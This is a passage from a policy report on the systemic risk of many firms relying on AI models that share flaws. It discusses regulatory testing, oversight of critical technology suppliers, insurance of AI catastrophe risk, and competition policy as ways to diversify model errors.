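
The second layer scores each model separately, so it requires no more protection for two models with identical flaws than for two with different flaws. The consistency score also comes from a standing set of tests, and shared tests are among the links between companies that the first layer is meant to cover. Developers who trained for a better score could make their models more alike. To avoid these problems, the coordinator could run the same hidden cases on every developer's model and publish how often the models fail together, after adjusting for how hard the cases are. Developers whose models failed together unusually often could face stricter requirements.

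Nobody has tried the scheme, and Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks is imperfect, because AI developers have no balance sheet of risks to audit and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. Precise-looking scores could give false assurance. A government could also misuse its access to developers' secrets, for example to demand back doors or punish companies it dislikes. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports and make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it.

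### Suppliers that a whole sector depends on

Some financial regulators already supervise shared suppliers directly. On 13 July 2026, British regulators began overseeing Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. The Bank of England and two other regulators will work with the four companies to reduce the risk that a disruption spreads through the financial system. Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) likewise lets European financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that many firms depend on.

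Britain chose these four companies for their cloud services, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI model that most banks used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules for the banks alone would not be enough. A bank answers for what its AI agent does, but the developer knows more about the agent's weaknesses and may keep that knowledge confidential. (Microsoft, one of the four designated suppliers, helped fund the research.) According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure because one attack could affect many industries.

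Supplier rules can limit the damage from a shared failure, though they do not change the number of developers or how similar their models are. A regulator could require banks to rehearse losing their main AI supplier and to keep another ready. The money spent on a backup is wasted if the second model has the same flaw. Banks would therefore need to know which models' errors overlap least, since products sold by different companies can share flaws.

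### Why insurers avoid shared failures

Insurance could make developers pay for the risks they create while leaving them free to choose how to build their models. An insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Insurance works well when accidents are independent. If an insurer covers 100 companies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a €10 million loss in a year, it expects to pay €10 million a year. Reserves of €50 million would cover every claim in more than 99.9 percent of years.

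If one flaw strikes all 100 companies at once, the average yearly cost is still €10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. It needs twenty times the reserves for the same average loss. It also learns almost nothing from many quiet years about how likely the bad one is. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others offer special cover for it.

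*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

A mutual insurer owned by the developers would give each of them a financial reason to care about the others' safety. It could also compare their models and charge more for shared flaws. But its safety conditions would apply to every major developer, so a mistake in them would affect them all, as a mistake in a law would. Competing insurers would set more varied conditions, though critics of regulation by insurance cite cases in which insurers charged too little for risk in order to win customers.

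### Would more suppliers bring different errors?

Competition policy addresses causes of concentration that safety rules cannot. Corrigan proposes three goals for American policy. Lawmakers could increase competition in computing power by making it easier to move work between cloud services, banning fees for taking data out, or creating a government-run cloud. They could give model developers a fairer chance by separating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from their other businesses, and by funding research into smaller models and other approaches. They could keep distribution open by stopping owners of app stores and office software from favouring their own AI products. Corrigan prefers rules set in advance for much of this, because antitrust cases can take so long that the damage is irreversible by the time a court decides.

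These measures have drawbacks. Corrigan cites research in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it, because rivals copy new products too quickly for the inventor to profit. If the race models are right, extra competitors at the frontier could also make developers less careful. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which subsidising computing for firms that adapt AI models benefits consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap.

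More suppliers might still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program in three programming languages. Many versions failed in the same way. This fits the studies of exam answers, in which changing the developer removed only part of the agreement between models.

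Corrigan's proposals differ in how much variety they are likely to add. Cheaper cloud services would help any newcomer, including one that copies the leaders. Support for open-weight models would bring in many small firms, but many of those might build on the same few models. Research into other approaches is the most direct way to get systems that make different errors, though some of it will fail.

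Corrigan argues that American export controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient way to build AI while its American rivals were all using the same expensive method. The controls blocked that method but left others open, so they may have added variety, at least until competitors learned from DeepSeek's published work.
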